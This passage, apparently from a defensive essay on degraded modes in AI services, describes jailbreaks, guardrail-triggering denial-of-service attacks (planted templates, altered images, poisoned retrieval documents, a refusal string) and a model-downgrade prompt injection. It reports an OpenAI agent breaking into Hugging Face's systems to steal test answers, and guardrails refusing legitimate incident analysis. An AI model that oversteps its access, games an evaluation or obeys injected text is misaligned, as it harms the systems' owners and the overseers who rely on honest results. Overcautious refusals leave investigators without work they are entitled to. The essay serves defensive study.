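The government and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the jailbreak behind the order. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's calls said Anthropic had brushed off officials' concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said officials had offered no details. Reuters reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

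Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the few flaws found in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In its later tests, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report.

Some outside experts agreed. Willison (2026) relays an account by the security specialist Kate Moussouris, who confirmed that the bypass amounted to asking the model to fix code with flaws that were already published or that the researchers had planted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

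Some evidence points the other way, though it concerns different jailbreaks. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards in single-turn conversations within hours and extended the method to agents within days. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that a limited jailbreak can still be dangerous if it targets a high-risk field.

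The public evidence on the technique Amazon reported favours Anthropic, since weaker models gave the same results. But the government may have acted on more than that report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." That evaluation isn't public. S&P Global (2026) adds that Kessler confirmed other agencies had done no review and said none was required.

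### Anthropic's severity scale

The two parties had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other available tools do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
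| Breadth | On how many different attack tasks does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

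The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0. Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already uncovered a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if it becomes much worse when combined with another open problem.

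A finding's severity level depends on when somebody assesses it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A finding's level can also rise as the technique becomes easier to discover. If one researcher has reported a technique in confidence, it becomes more serious once somebody posts it publicly, and the operator should then reconsider the scope.

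The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June. Anthropic's account put the capability gain at zero, which makes the jailbreak level 0 regardless of its other scores, while the officials' account put the gain close to the maximum. But the scale would at least have focused the argument on a question both sides could test, which was whether weaker models could do the same things.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the usual rating for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the proposed system considers capability gains, scope and how easily attackers can deploy a jailbreak.

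An operator could translate the levels into scopes roughly like this:

| Severity | Possible restriction |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; keep the report |
| 1 | Block requests that match the technique |
| 2 | Also restrict accounts that try it repeatedly |
| 3 | Withdraw the exposed capability from everyone except verified users |
| 4 | Withdraw the capability from everyone, or the whole model if nobody can separate the two |

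The individual scores are probably a better guide than the total. The breadth score suggests how much of the model to restrict, because a jailbreak that works on one task doesn't justify blocking twenty. The discoverability score suggests how many people to restrict. If only one user knows the technique, suspending that user's account may be enough, but suspending accounts one by one won't contain a technique posted on a public forum.

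Level 3 assumes that the operator can recognise verified users. If it can't, legitimate users lose access too. For example, Anthropic's policy is to block professional security work, such as penetration testing, for all Fable 5 users until the company has better controls for limiting access to people it can trust.

That scale covers jailbreaks, so it doesn't help much with the email assistant's white paragraph. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates agents from 0 to 6 by the worst action they took. The rating depends on the privilege the action used, whether it crossed a scope boundary, and whether anyone can reverse it. At level 6, for instance, an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, one defence allowed no successful attacks by the usual measure but still let an action cross a scope boundary. An operator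 could restrict just the session if an attempt stayed inside one mailbox, and the whole organisation if it reached a shared folder.

### What has to be true before a restriction ends

An hour without alarms is weak evidence that an attack is over, since attackers can wait. The exit condition should require the operator to have removed the cause, or to have tested a fix for it. For the email assistant, removing the cause involves more than deleting the supplier's page:

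1. The service saves a copy of the page where investigators can read it and no model will.
2. It starts a new session from the manager's original request, because a summary left in the old one may repeat the hidden instruction.
3. It holds every memory note, draft, forwarding rule and calendar entry that the assistant created after reading the page, until somebody has checked them.
4. It ends any helper agents that received text from the old session.
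5. It blocks the page's address, so that the new session doesn't fetch the same paragraph again.

Who should lift a restriction depends on its scope. Code can lift a restriction on one session once it has finished these steps. The user can help by checking held drafts, but shouldn't be able to lift a restriction that their own requests triggered. If someone may have stolen the password, the operator needs to contact the account's owner through a channel the thief doesn't control. For restrictions on an organisation or a capability, it makes sense to let any engineer on duty impose them but require two people to lift them, including one who isn't under pressure to restore service.

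Timers are a weaker exit condition because a patient attacker can wait for them to expire. OpenAI's appeal instructions refer to a seven-day period, which is long enough to discourage casual misuse. Customers who think OpenAI has limited them wrongly can ask support to restore access sooner. If a timer is the only practical choice, the operator can watch the account more closely for a while after the timer expires.

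Capabilities should return in order of the harm they allow, starting with the least harmful. The email assistant would get reading and searching back first, then drafting, then sending to people the user has written to before, then sending to anyone. If something goes wrong after drafting returns but before sending is restored, nothing will have left the account.

### Circuit breakers and trial traffic

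Software engineers have a standard method for testing whether a broken service has recovered, called a circuit breaker. It has three states. When the breaker is closed, requests flow normally. After too many failures it opens and blocks every request. After a wait it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again and the wait starts over. (The words run opposite to "fail open" and "fail closed", because an open breaker blocks everything.)

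An operator can restore sending in the same way, starting with 1% of sessions. Choosing those sessions at random stops an attacker from arranging to be among them. The trial quickly shows whether the restored capability works and how often a new check flags harmless messages.

A trial of restored service provides very little evidence about whether an assistant is still vulnerable to attack. If 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, a trial of 10,000 sessions will contain about one. A vulnerable assistant will therefore handle nearly all of its trial sessions perfectly, whereas a crashed server will fail most of its trial requests.

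The operator therefore has to test the fix by replaying the original attack and many variations of it in test accounts. If the fix missed 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent attempts would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So about 300 varied attempts without a miss are reasonable evidence that the fix blocks more than 99% of attempts like these. Repeating the same message 300 times would be much weaker evidence, and no amount of this testing can show whether the fix blocks techniques that nobody has thought of.

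### Keeping the service from switching back and forth

If a service uses the same threshold to impose and lift a restriction, it can switch back and forth between levels. In the invented example, the email assistant becomes read-only when the chance of an attack passes 0.2%. Suppose the estimate for one account drifts between 0.15% and 0.25% as new flags arrive and old ones lose weight. The manager could lose the ability to draft messages at ten o'clock and get it back at eleven.

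Engineers avoid repeated switching between modes with hysteresis, a stricter threshold for leaving a restricted mode than for entering it. The operator can use the cost of switching to judge how far apart to set the two thresholds. At a 0.15% chance of attack, lifting the read-only restriction saves an expected $3.75 per session. At 0.1%, it saves $7.50. If lifting the restriction and later reimposing it costs $60 in interrupted work, lifting it pays only if it stays lifted for at least 16 sessions at 0.15%, or eight at 0.1%. The operator might enter read-only mode at 0.2% and leave it only after the estimate has stayed below 0.1% for a day.

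Lengthening the wait before restoring full service after each relapse also helps, say from an hour to two and then to four. Spacecraft were likewise most likely to enter safe mode again just after the last time. The wait needs an upper limit and a human review, or an account with a run of false positives could stay restricted for months.

### How Fable 5 came back

The government decided when the models could return. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, and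 the large cloud providers followed soon after.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back before Fable 5, but only to a short list of known organisations, while Fable 5 was for anyone with an account. This order seems to contradict the advice to restore low-risk capabilities first, but the government lowered the risk by limiting the users instead of the capabilities. An operator can only do this if it knows who its users are.

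The main evidence for reopening was that Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that when the classifier misses, the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

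Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards in place before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Testing by someone other than the operator is a good exit condition, but if the original safeguards were that strong, it is unclear why they had justified a suspension.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that produced more false positives. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained of restricted coding and of blocks on basic biology questions. The biology blocks probably date from Fable 5's original launch, since the new classifier targets cybersecurity. An exit condition should limit false positives as well as missed attacks, or the operator can meet it by blocking more harmless work.

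Anthropic also kept looking for failures after reopening. It launched a programme for researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

An independent test four weeks later was encouraging. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI did not compare Fable 5 before and after the suspension, so the result doesn't show how much the new classifier contributed.

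## Attackers who trigger a degraded mode to deny service

If outsiders can set off a trigger, they can decide when the service is available. Even if the operator restores full service after each false alarm, the attacker can raise another a minute later.

Account lockout is a familiar example. If a company locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords, it stops a thief from guessing thousands of passwords, but it also lets anyone who knows an employee's email address lock that employee out. Five guesses every half hour, or 240 a day, keep the account locked almost permanently. To lock out 10,000 employees, an attacker needs about 28 guesses a second, which one laptop can send. A company can reduce the damage by slowing down guesses from unfamiliar devices while still letting the owner log in from their usual laptop.

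In July 2023, protesters from Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of driverless taxis in San Francisco, put orange traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars. Each car stopped and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. Stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object on the car, but the protesters could trigger it with easily found cones and no technical skill, and a remote worker couldn't lift the cone off.

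An AI service constantly reads text and images from strangers, so attackers have many more chances to trigger its degraded mode. They can stall a guardrail until it times out, as Zhou and colleagues did, or get a working guardrail to reject harmless requests.

### Text planted in a prompt template

Many apps wrap each request to an AI service in a saved template, which might tell the model to answer briefly and in plain English. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), an early study of this kind of attack first posted in 2024, examined what happens when an attacker slips a few words into the template. The attack started from a harmful request that a guardrail already rejected. A program then repeatedly swapped and deleted words, keeping versions that were shorter and looked less harmful but made the guardrail reject harmless requests. The result was often a phrase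 of about 30 characters that meant little to a human reader.

They then added the text to questions, programming problems and reading exercises that the program hadn't used. These are the results with the text at the end of the request:

| Guardrail or model | What the attacker could see | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's weights | 97–99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its answers | 85% |
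| GPT-3.5 | Only its answers | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Only its answers | 16% |

Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 reject 66% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o rejected only 0.7%. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger, with rejections rising from 54% for the original to 84% for Llama Guard 3 when the text was placed at a random position. This may be because developers focused more on catching harmful requests than on avoiding false positives.

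The attacker first has to change the template. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest exploiting a flaw in the user's app or publishing a useful-looking template for people to copy. Someone who can change files on a victim's computer can usually do worse, so the shared template seems the more realistic danger. If a company copies one into its customer service app, the app could stop working for every customer, and the cause would be hard to spot because the text looks like a typing error.

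An attacker who can influence a model's training can cause refusals without using a strange phrase. After fine-tuning on 10 examples of harmless questions followed by refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests. With 20 examples that tied the refusals to an ordinary sentence about following instructions, it refused 78% of requests containing that sentence. GPT-4o was much harder to corrupt, with refusal rates of 2% and 13%.

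Two of the defences designed for jailbreaks weakened the template attack, but with some versions the guardrail caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

Later research suggests why harmless text can set off a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests. A training example about faking a celebrity endorsement could make a model more likely to refuse ordinary questions about actors and advertising. Attackers can search for these associations, but honest users will also trigger them by accident.

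### Altered images

The same attack works with pictures, and the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's app. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who slightly alters ordinary photographs and posts them on image-sharing sites. When someone later uploads one to an AI service and asks for help editing it, the guardrail rejects the request.

The attacker can't know what users will ask, so the image has to work with any question. Shi and colleagues adjusted the pixels until the guardrail's internal representation of the photograph resembled its representations of many unsafe images. Matching a single unsafe image worked 38% of the time, while matching 100 worked 85% of the time. The altered images caused four guardrails to reject 76% to 86% of realistic requests that the attacker hadn't seen. On one guardrail, compressing the image reduced the success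 rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing it reduced the rate to 61%.

The attacker can also choose which violation the guardrail reports. In 77% to 81% of tests, the guardrail classified a harmless photograph under the category the researchers wanted, such as violent crime or sexual content. If the service punishes accounts for repeated violations, a user could lose an account over harmless photographs.

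The attack requires the guardrail's weights, which anyone can download for the four models tested. Images made for one guardrail fooled another in fewer than 4% of tests. Shi and colleagues point out that this would suit a malicious competitor whose own guardrail would be unaffected. But it also means defenders can easily check a suspicious flag by running the image through a second guardrail.

Operators may be unable to avoid this risk by leaving images unchecked. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a text-only guardrail blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text but none when the same words were sent as images. A guardrail that could read images blocked 99 in either form. The paper recommends checking images but warns that this also blocks more harmless traffic, which attackers can exploit to deny service.

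### Documents planted in a search collection

Many AI services search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the user's question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted documents that make the model refuse to answer. Each document has one part that resembles an expected question, so that the search finds it, and another that draws the model's attention to a forbidden request. The model declines that request and never answers the user.

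An attacker could plant such a document by editing a public encyclopedia, publishing a web page or bribing an insider. In one test, Suo and colleagues added 785 documents to a collection of 5.2 million, and GPT-3.5 then refused 92% of the 4,232 targeted questions, or about five per document. The attacker in this test knew which search model the service used. An attacker without that knowledge needed one document per question, but could copy the question into it.

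When the attacker didn't know the search model, GPT-4 refused 79% of the target questions on one collection but only about 25% on each of the other two. Suo and colleagues had excluded questions that the system couldn't answer before the attack, which made up 43% of the questions on the first collection. All eight models are well behind current ones. Newer models may be better at ignoring an irrelevant request in a document, but they may also be better at recognising a forbidden one, so it is hard to guess the rate today.

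Several plausible defences failed:

- Rewording the user's question raised the attack's success from 95% to 97%.
- Removing exact duplicates did nothing, because every planted document was slightly different.
- Retrieving more documents made the attack work better, although the extra ones were mostly harmless.

A filter for unnatural text detected the planted documents because their two parts fitted together badly. Suo and colleagues expect that attackers could fix this by having a language model write the transition between them.

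Retrieved documents can also cause errors in a separate guardrail. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (2025) reports that adding them reversed the verdicts of one model, GPT-oss-20B, in about 15% of cases when it was checking answers. A sudden rise in flags after the document collection changes may therefore not be caused by an attacker.

### Claude's refusal test string

Anthropic's documentation once included a fixed string of characters that made Claude refuse. The string let developers test how their apps behave when Claude stops halfway through an answer, without having to write a harmful request. But Claude also refused when the string appeared in a web page, file or support ticket it was reading. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that outsiders could therefore stop any Claude-based service that read their text.

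The refusals could continue for hours, because the string stayed in the conversation history until somebody removed it or started a new conversation. In a shared chat, one person could block the assistant for everyone.

At least one outsider, the blogger Aphyr, used the string openly. Tired of spam written by language models, Aphyr added it to every page of a blog to stop Claude from reading them. A test conversation ended with a notice that safety filters had paused the chat. The block didn't take effect at once, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one. Aphyr thought the string would also keep Claude out of code repositories.

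A blogger may have good reasons to keep an AI away from a personal site, but the same method would have worked on someone else's page. According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer triggers the refusal.

Other operators can avoid the mistake by putting such test features in the request settings, which only the developer controls. They can trigger their own drills the same way. If the email assistant goes into read-only mode whenever it reads a test phrase, someone will eventually put that phrase in an email.

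### When the evidence looks like an attack

People investigating an attack can lose service without anyone planning it, because they have to work with attack code. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, names the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

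The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and any stolen credentials stayed inside the company. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), identifies the intruder as an OpenAI agent that was trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the same timeline, open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, decoded most of the agent's encrypted payloads.

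The guardrails correctly detected attack code in the log, but they had no way to identify who submitted it or why. Better text classification would not have solved this, because an attacker and an investigator can submit the same commands. An operator needs other evidence, such as verification of the security team before the incident. Otherwise, an intruder who knows which AI tools the victim uses could leave text in the logs to trigger the guardrails and block the investigation, though nobody has reported that this happened at Hugging Face.

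Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It also says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive said more bluntly in Fortune (2026) that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Hugging Face has an interest in this advice because its business depends on open models, but its own staff ran into the problem it describes.

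In August, Cisco's security research group, Talos, made a broader criticism. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the time security teams lose when a guardrail refuses legitimate work, and argues that attackers avoid this penalty by choosing models that don't refuse. Talos recommends that companies measure how often their models refuse, then arrange a fallback they control. They could run a model on their own hardware, rent capacity from a provider that adds no filters, or automatically send refused requests to a less restricted model. Its most speculative suggestion is a model that companies in the same industry pay for and govern together.

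Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it could gain if companies followed this advice. Talos also says that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face's own account doesn't include this claim. Measuring refusals is sensible regardless of the rest of the advice. The automatic fallback needs more caution, because an attacker who can cause a refusal could get a less restricted model to read the request. It would be safer to limit the fallback to named investigators working on saved evidence, with no tools that can act on live systems.

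### One document and 1,000 sessions

How much a planted document costs users depends mostly on what the operator restricts. Suppose an attacker plants one in a collection that the email assistant searches. The text sets off two detectors. The operator's software treats them as independent, so it estimates a 39% chance of an attack and moves the session to Level 3, which turns the AI off. If 1,000 sessions retrieve the document in one day, users lose $100 of work in each, or $100,000 in all.

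The operator could instead remove the document, start new sessions from the users' original requests and keep them at Level 1, where nothing leaves the account. This costs $5 a session, or $5,000. The new sessions still carry some risk, because the assistant reads other outside content. With the 0.02% chance of an attack used earlier for such sessions, the totals are:

| Response | Lost work | Expected loss from attacks | Total |
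|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the document in place and turn the AI off | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Remove it and continue at Level 1 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Remove it and return to full service | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

These figures exclude the staff time needed to find the document, but even adding a few thousand dollars for that would not change the order of the first two rows.

The operator doesn't have to decide whether the document caused a false alarm or contained a real injection, because the new sessions won't include the document either way. If the injection might have been real, the operator also has to check what the assistant saved after reading the document.

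### Tracing a flag to its source

To remove a document, the operator has to know which one caused the flag. The service should therefore record where each piece of text in a session came from. The likely sources differ in who can plant the text and how to get rid of it:

| Source | Who could have planted the text | Who loses service | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | The user, or someone with the user's password | That user | Changing the request, or securing the account |
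| A prompt template | Whoever wrote or altered it | Everyone who uses the template | A clean copy |
| An uploaded image | Whoever published the image | Everyone who uploads it | Overruling the guardrail, or a different image |
| A retrieved document | Anyone who can edit the collection | Everyone whose question retrieves it | Removing the document |
| The conversation history | Anyone whose text the assistant read earlier | Everyone in the conversation | Deleting that text |

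The operator also has to find out whether the guardrail or the model refused. This takes almost no effort, because a guardrail normally replaces the answer with a fixed message that software can count. In one set of tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, where the guardrail and the model read the same encoded attacks, the guardrail produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals. Adjusting the guardrail would have left most of those refusals in place.

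If the service hasn't recorded which part of the session triggered the guardrail, it can rerun the check with parts removed. If one of 16 documents is responsible, testing half of the remaining candidates each time finds it in four checks. This method can fail if the attacker has planted two documents, because removing either one leaves the other. Testing each document separately takes 16 checks and finds both, provided each triggers the guardrail on its own.

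A second guardrail of a different kind can help with images. If one guardrail flags a holiday photograph for violent crime and an unrelated one doesn't flag it, the first may be reacting to altered pixels. Since fewer than 4% of the altered images fooled a different guardrail, disagreement is a good reason not to punish the account, but it doesn't justify letting every such image through, because the second guardrail may have missed something. An attacker who knew both models could also try to fool both, which Shi and colleagues didn't test.

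Once the operator finds the source, it can quarantine the content instead of the people who read it. But a quarantine can also deny service. If anyone can comment on the supplier's page, a competitor could post a suspicious paragraph there and get the whole page blocked. The operator should remove as little as possible, here only the comment, and let users open the original page themselves.

The service can delete the suspicious text from the conversation history, along with anything that repeats it, then retry the request once. Deleting the whole conversation would be simpler, but a user might lose an hour of work because of one bad web page. If the retry also fails, the service should stop and ask for help, since further retries could give a real attack more chances to succeed.

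### Limiting what one source can do

A thousand flags from one document show only that the document sets off the detector, which the first few flags had already shown. The operator can therefore limit how far any one source can raise the restrictions. For example, a single document might be able to put the sessions that read it into read-only mode, but not turn off the AI or restrict other sessions.

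This limit fits the threshold rule, under which two flags from detectors that make the same mistakes justified only read-only mode. Turning the AI off should require evidence that didn't come from the document's text, such as a suspicious action by the assistant. A person could also approve turning it off.

With the limit in place, if the document really is part of an attack, read-only mode still leaves 5% of the expected loss, or $2,500 a session in the invented example. An operator might lift the limit for a source that reviewers have confirmed as malicious. Attackers can also get around the limit by spreading the text over many documents, so it should apply to websites and uploaders as well as to single pages.

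Without such limits, an attacker can also make real attacks harder to find among false alarms. eSecurity Planet's *EchoGram* describes a technique, found by the security firm HiddenLayer, that can flood a monitoring system with false positives. In the earlier example, 80 of 10,079 flagged sessions were real attacks, or 0.8%. If an attacker causes 100,000 more flags, the share falls to 0.07%. That is too low to justify read-only mode, so an operator who applied the rule to all flags together would relax restrictions even on the 80 real attacks. Reviewing the extra flags at five minutes each would also take more than 8,000 hours. If the operator can trace the flood to one source and count it as one flag, the share stays at about 0.8%.

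### Charging for refusals

An operator can also make false alarms and probing more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that Claude's classifiers refuse before it writes anything, in order to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale." The charge depends on the category:

| Reason for the refusal | Charged if Claude has written nothing? |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
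| Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Extracting Claude's reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms, or no stated category | No |

If Claude refuses after it has started to answer, the developer pays for the request and the partial answer in every category. As of September 2026, Anthropic says it charges for earlier refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, and that the list of categories may change.

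Even when false positives are rare overall, a few customers can get many of them. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial life science work and harmless machine learning work can trigger these classifiers. A biologist may therefore pay repeatedly for requests that Claude wrongly refused. If a fallback model then answers, the biologist pays for both the refusal and the answer, although Anthropic gives a credit towards the cost of loading the conversation into the second model.

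The charge can also cost honest users more per refusal than it costs attackers. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens. An attacker testing the classifier with 400-token requests could try 1,000 versions for $2. A researcher whose agent sends a 200,000-token history with each request would pay $1 for a single refusal. Rate limits would probably slow a determined attacker more than a $2 charge would.

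Charging for refusals doesn't help against planted text, because the sender of the request pays rather than the attacker. If somebody plants a document that looks like dangerous biology, every company whose assistant reads it could pay for the refusal and use up part of its rate limit. An operator could charge only when an account has many refusals and the flagged text came from the user's own messages, but it would then need to trace each flag to its source before billing.

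## Attackers who trigger a degraded mode to steer the system

In a downgrade attack, the attacker forces a system into a weaker configuration and then exploits it. An attacker might push the email assistant into degraded mode so that a weaker model reads their web page, or so that their email arrives while nothing is checking the inbox. These attackers need the assistant to keep working in degraded mode, whereas someone who wants to deny service has succeeded once it stops.

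Downgrade attacks can be harder to notice than denial of service. In a denial-of-service attack, locked-out users complain, and a thousand flags from one document are easy to spot. But an attacker who wants to steer the system may need to trigger the degraded mode only once, and everyone else will think the safeguards worked.

### POODLE and the browser's second attempt

To open a secure connection, a browser offers the newest version of the encryption protocol it supports, and the server can reply with an older one. In the early 2010s, bugs in some servers made this negotiation fail, and browsers worked around them by retrying with successively older versions.

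The last resort was SSL 3.0. According to Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014), it was nearly 18 years old, and nearly all browsers still supported it. The technical advisory by Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), *This POODLE Bites*, explains how someone who controls the network, such as the operator of a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, could exploit the retries:

1. The attacker blocks every attempt to connect with a newer version.
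2. The browser falls back to SSL 3.0, as it would for an old server.
3. The attacker alters some of the encrypted messages. SSL 3.0 can't fully verify the padding at the end of a message, so the server occasionally accepts an altered one.
4. Each accepted message reveals one byte of the cookie that keeps the user logged in.

Each byte takes about 256 requests, so a 20-byte cookie takes about 5,000. The browser makers had assumed that a failed connection meant an old server or a network fault. That was probably true nearly every time, but anyone who could interrupt the traffic could also make a connection fail on purpose.

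Removing SSL 3.0 from either the browser or the server stops the attack completely. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) describes a fix for organisations that still needed it. When a browser retries with an older version, it adds a marker to show that this is a fallback. If the server recognises the marker and supports a newer version, it refuses the connection. An old server doesn't recognise the marker and connects as before. The attacker can still block the connection but can no longer force it onto an older version.

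The marker works because the server can check the retry against the versions it supports, so the browser doesn't have to infer them from a failure. But both sides need the update, and the server will also refuse a retry that followed an ordinary network glitch. The browser should then start again with its newest version. Moeller and Langley accept that browser makers might leave the marker out while a new version is still unreliable, provided the older one is secure enough, which SSL 3.0 wasn't.

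### Ransomware in Windows Safe Mode

Windows Safe Mode starts a computer with very little software running so that someone can repair it. Most security programs don't run in this mode. Brandt, in *Snatch ransomware reboots PCs into Safe Mode to bypass protection*, describes criminals who restarted their victims' computers in Safe Mode and then encrypted the files. Sophos, the security firm that investigated the attacks, believed the technique was new when it published *Report Details Changing Snatch TTPs, including Rebooting PCs into Safe Mode* (2019).

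Safe Mode's designers seem to have assumed that whoever starts it is trying to fix the computer, and that any extra program, including the antivirus, might be causing the problem.

An administrator can normally switch off unwanted programs, but security software often resists, so Safe Mode may still help attackers who already have an administrator's password. In one case, the criminals had guessed such a password and spent weeks inside the company's network. According to Brandt, they tried to stop Sophos' programs on some machines and failed. Sophos has an interest in that claim because it sells the programs, but the claim would explain why the criminals went to the trouble of restarting in Safe Mode.

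An AI service has the same weakness if its logging or guardrails start along with the full set of tools and nobody has checked that they also start with the reduced set.

### Drones and false GPS signals

Consumer drones on autopilot depend on GPS and switch to a fail-safe mode when they lose the signal. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, studied whether guards could use that mode to steer a hostile drone away from an airport or a military base. With government approval, they broadcast false GPS signals at four drone models.

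| Drone | When it loses GPS | When it picks up a signal again, real or false |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 and Phantom 4 | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its planned route |
| 3DR Solo | Hovers without GPS | Keeps hovering without GPS until the pilot gives a command |

A hovering drone corrects for wind, so a DJI drone flies west if a false GPS signal shows it drifting east. A signal that shows the Bebop straying from its route can similarly draw it off course. Noh and colleagues write that the recovery procedure "was designed without considering GPS spoofing". Its designers had assumed that a signal that returns after being lost is real, which is reasonable in a city where tall buildings often block GPS.

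The Solo was harder to steer because it ignores GPS once it enters fail-safe mode. But brief GPS errors are common, so it enters the mode only after about a second of bad readings. The team moved the false position gradually enough that the fail-safe never started. In field experiments and simulations, they steered the Solo to within 9 degrees of the direction they wanted. For the other three drones, the upper bound on this error ranged from 3 to 20 degrees.

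If the email assistant left read-only mode because the next few pages looked clean, it would have the Bebop's weakness, since the attacker may have written those pages too. Waiting for a person before leaving the mode, as the Solo does, fixes this weakness, but it doesn't help against an attacker who never triggers the mode.

### A web page that changes the model

Claude's classifiers check everything the model reads, so someone who writes a web page or a code file can cause a switch from Fable 5 to a less capable model. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are equally broad.

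veganmosfet (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8*, calls this a "Model Downgrade Attack" and reports an experiment with it. The user asked Claude Code to summarise a project, starting on Fable 5. A file in the project contained a puzzle that resembled a security exercise, so the classifiers stepped in and Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8. The puzzle led Opus 4.8 to a harmless script, which it inspected before running. It then inspected a similar second script much less carefully, and that one contained hidden code. In all ten runs, the attacker's code ended up running on the user's computer.

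The experiment shows that a file can force the switch and that Opus 4.8 can be fooled afterwards. But veganmosfet never ran the attack against Fable 5 alone, so it might have worked without the switch. The permission prompts were also off, which removed a protection that many users have.

Published tests give some idea of how much a switch reduces resistance to prompt injection. The table uses Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, with figures from The Decoder and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Each percentage is the attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

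| Change of model | What leads to it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | A cybersecurity flag | 2.8% | 5.5% |
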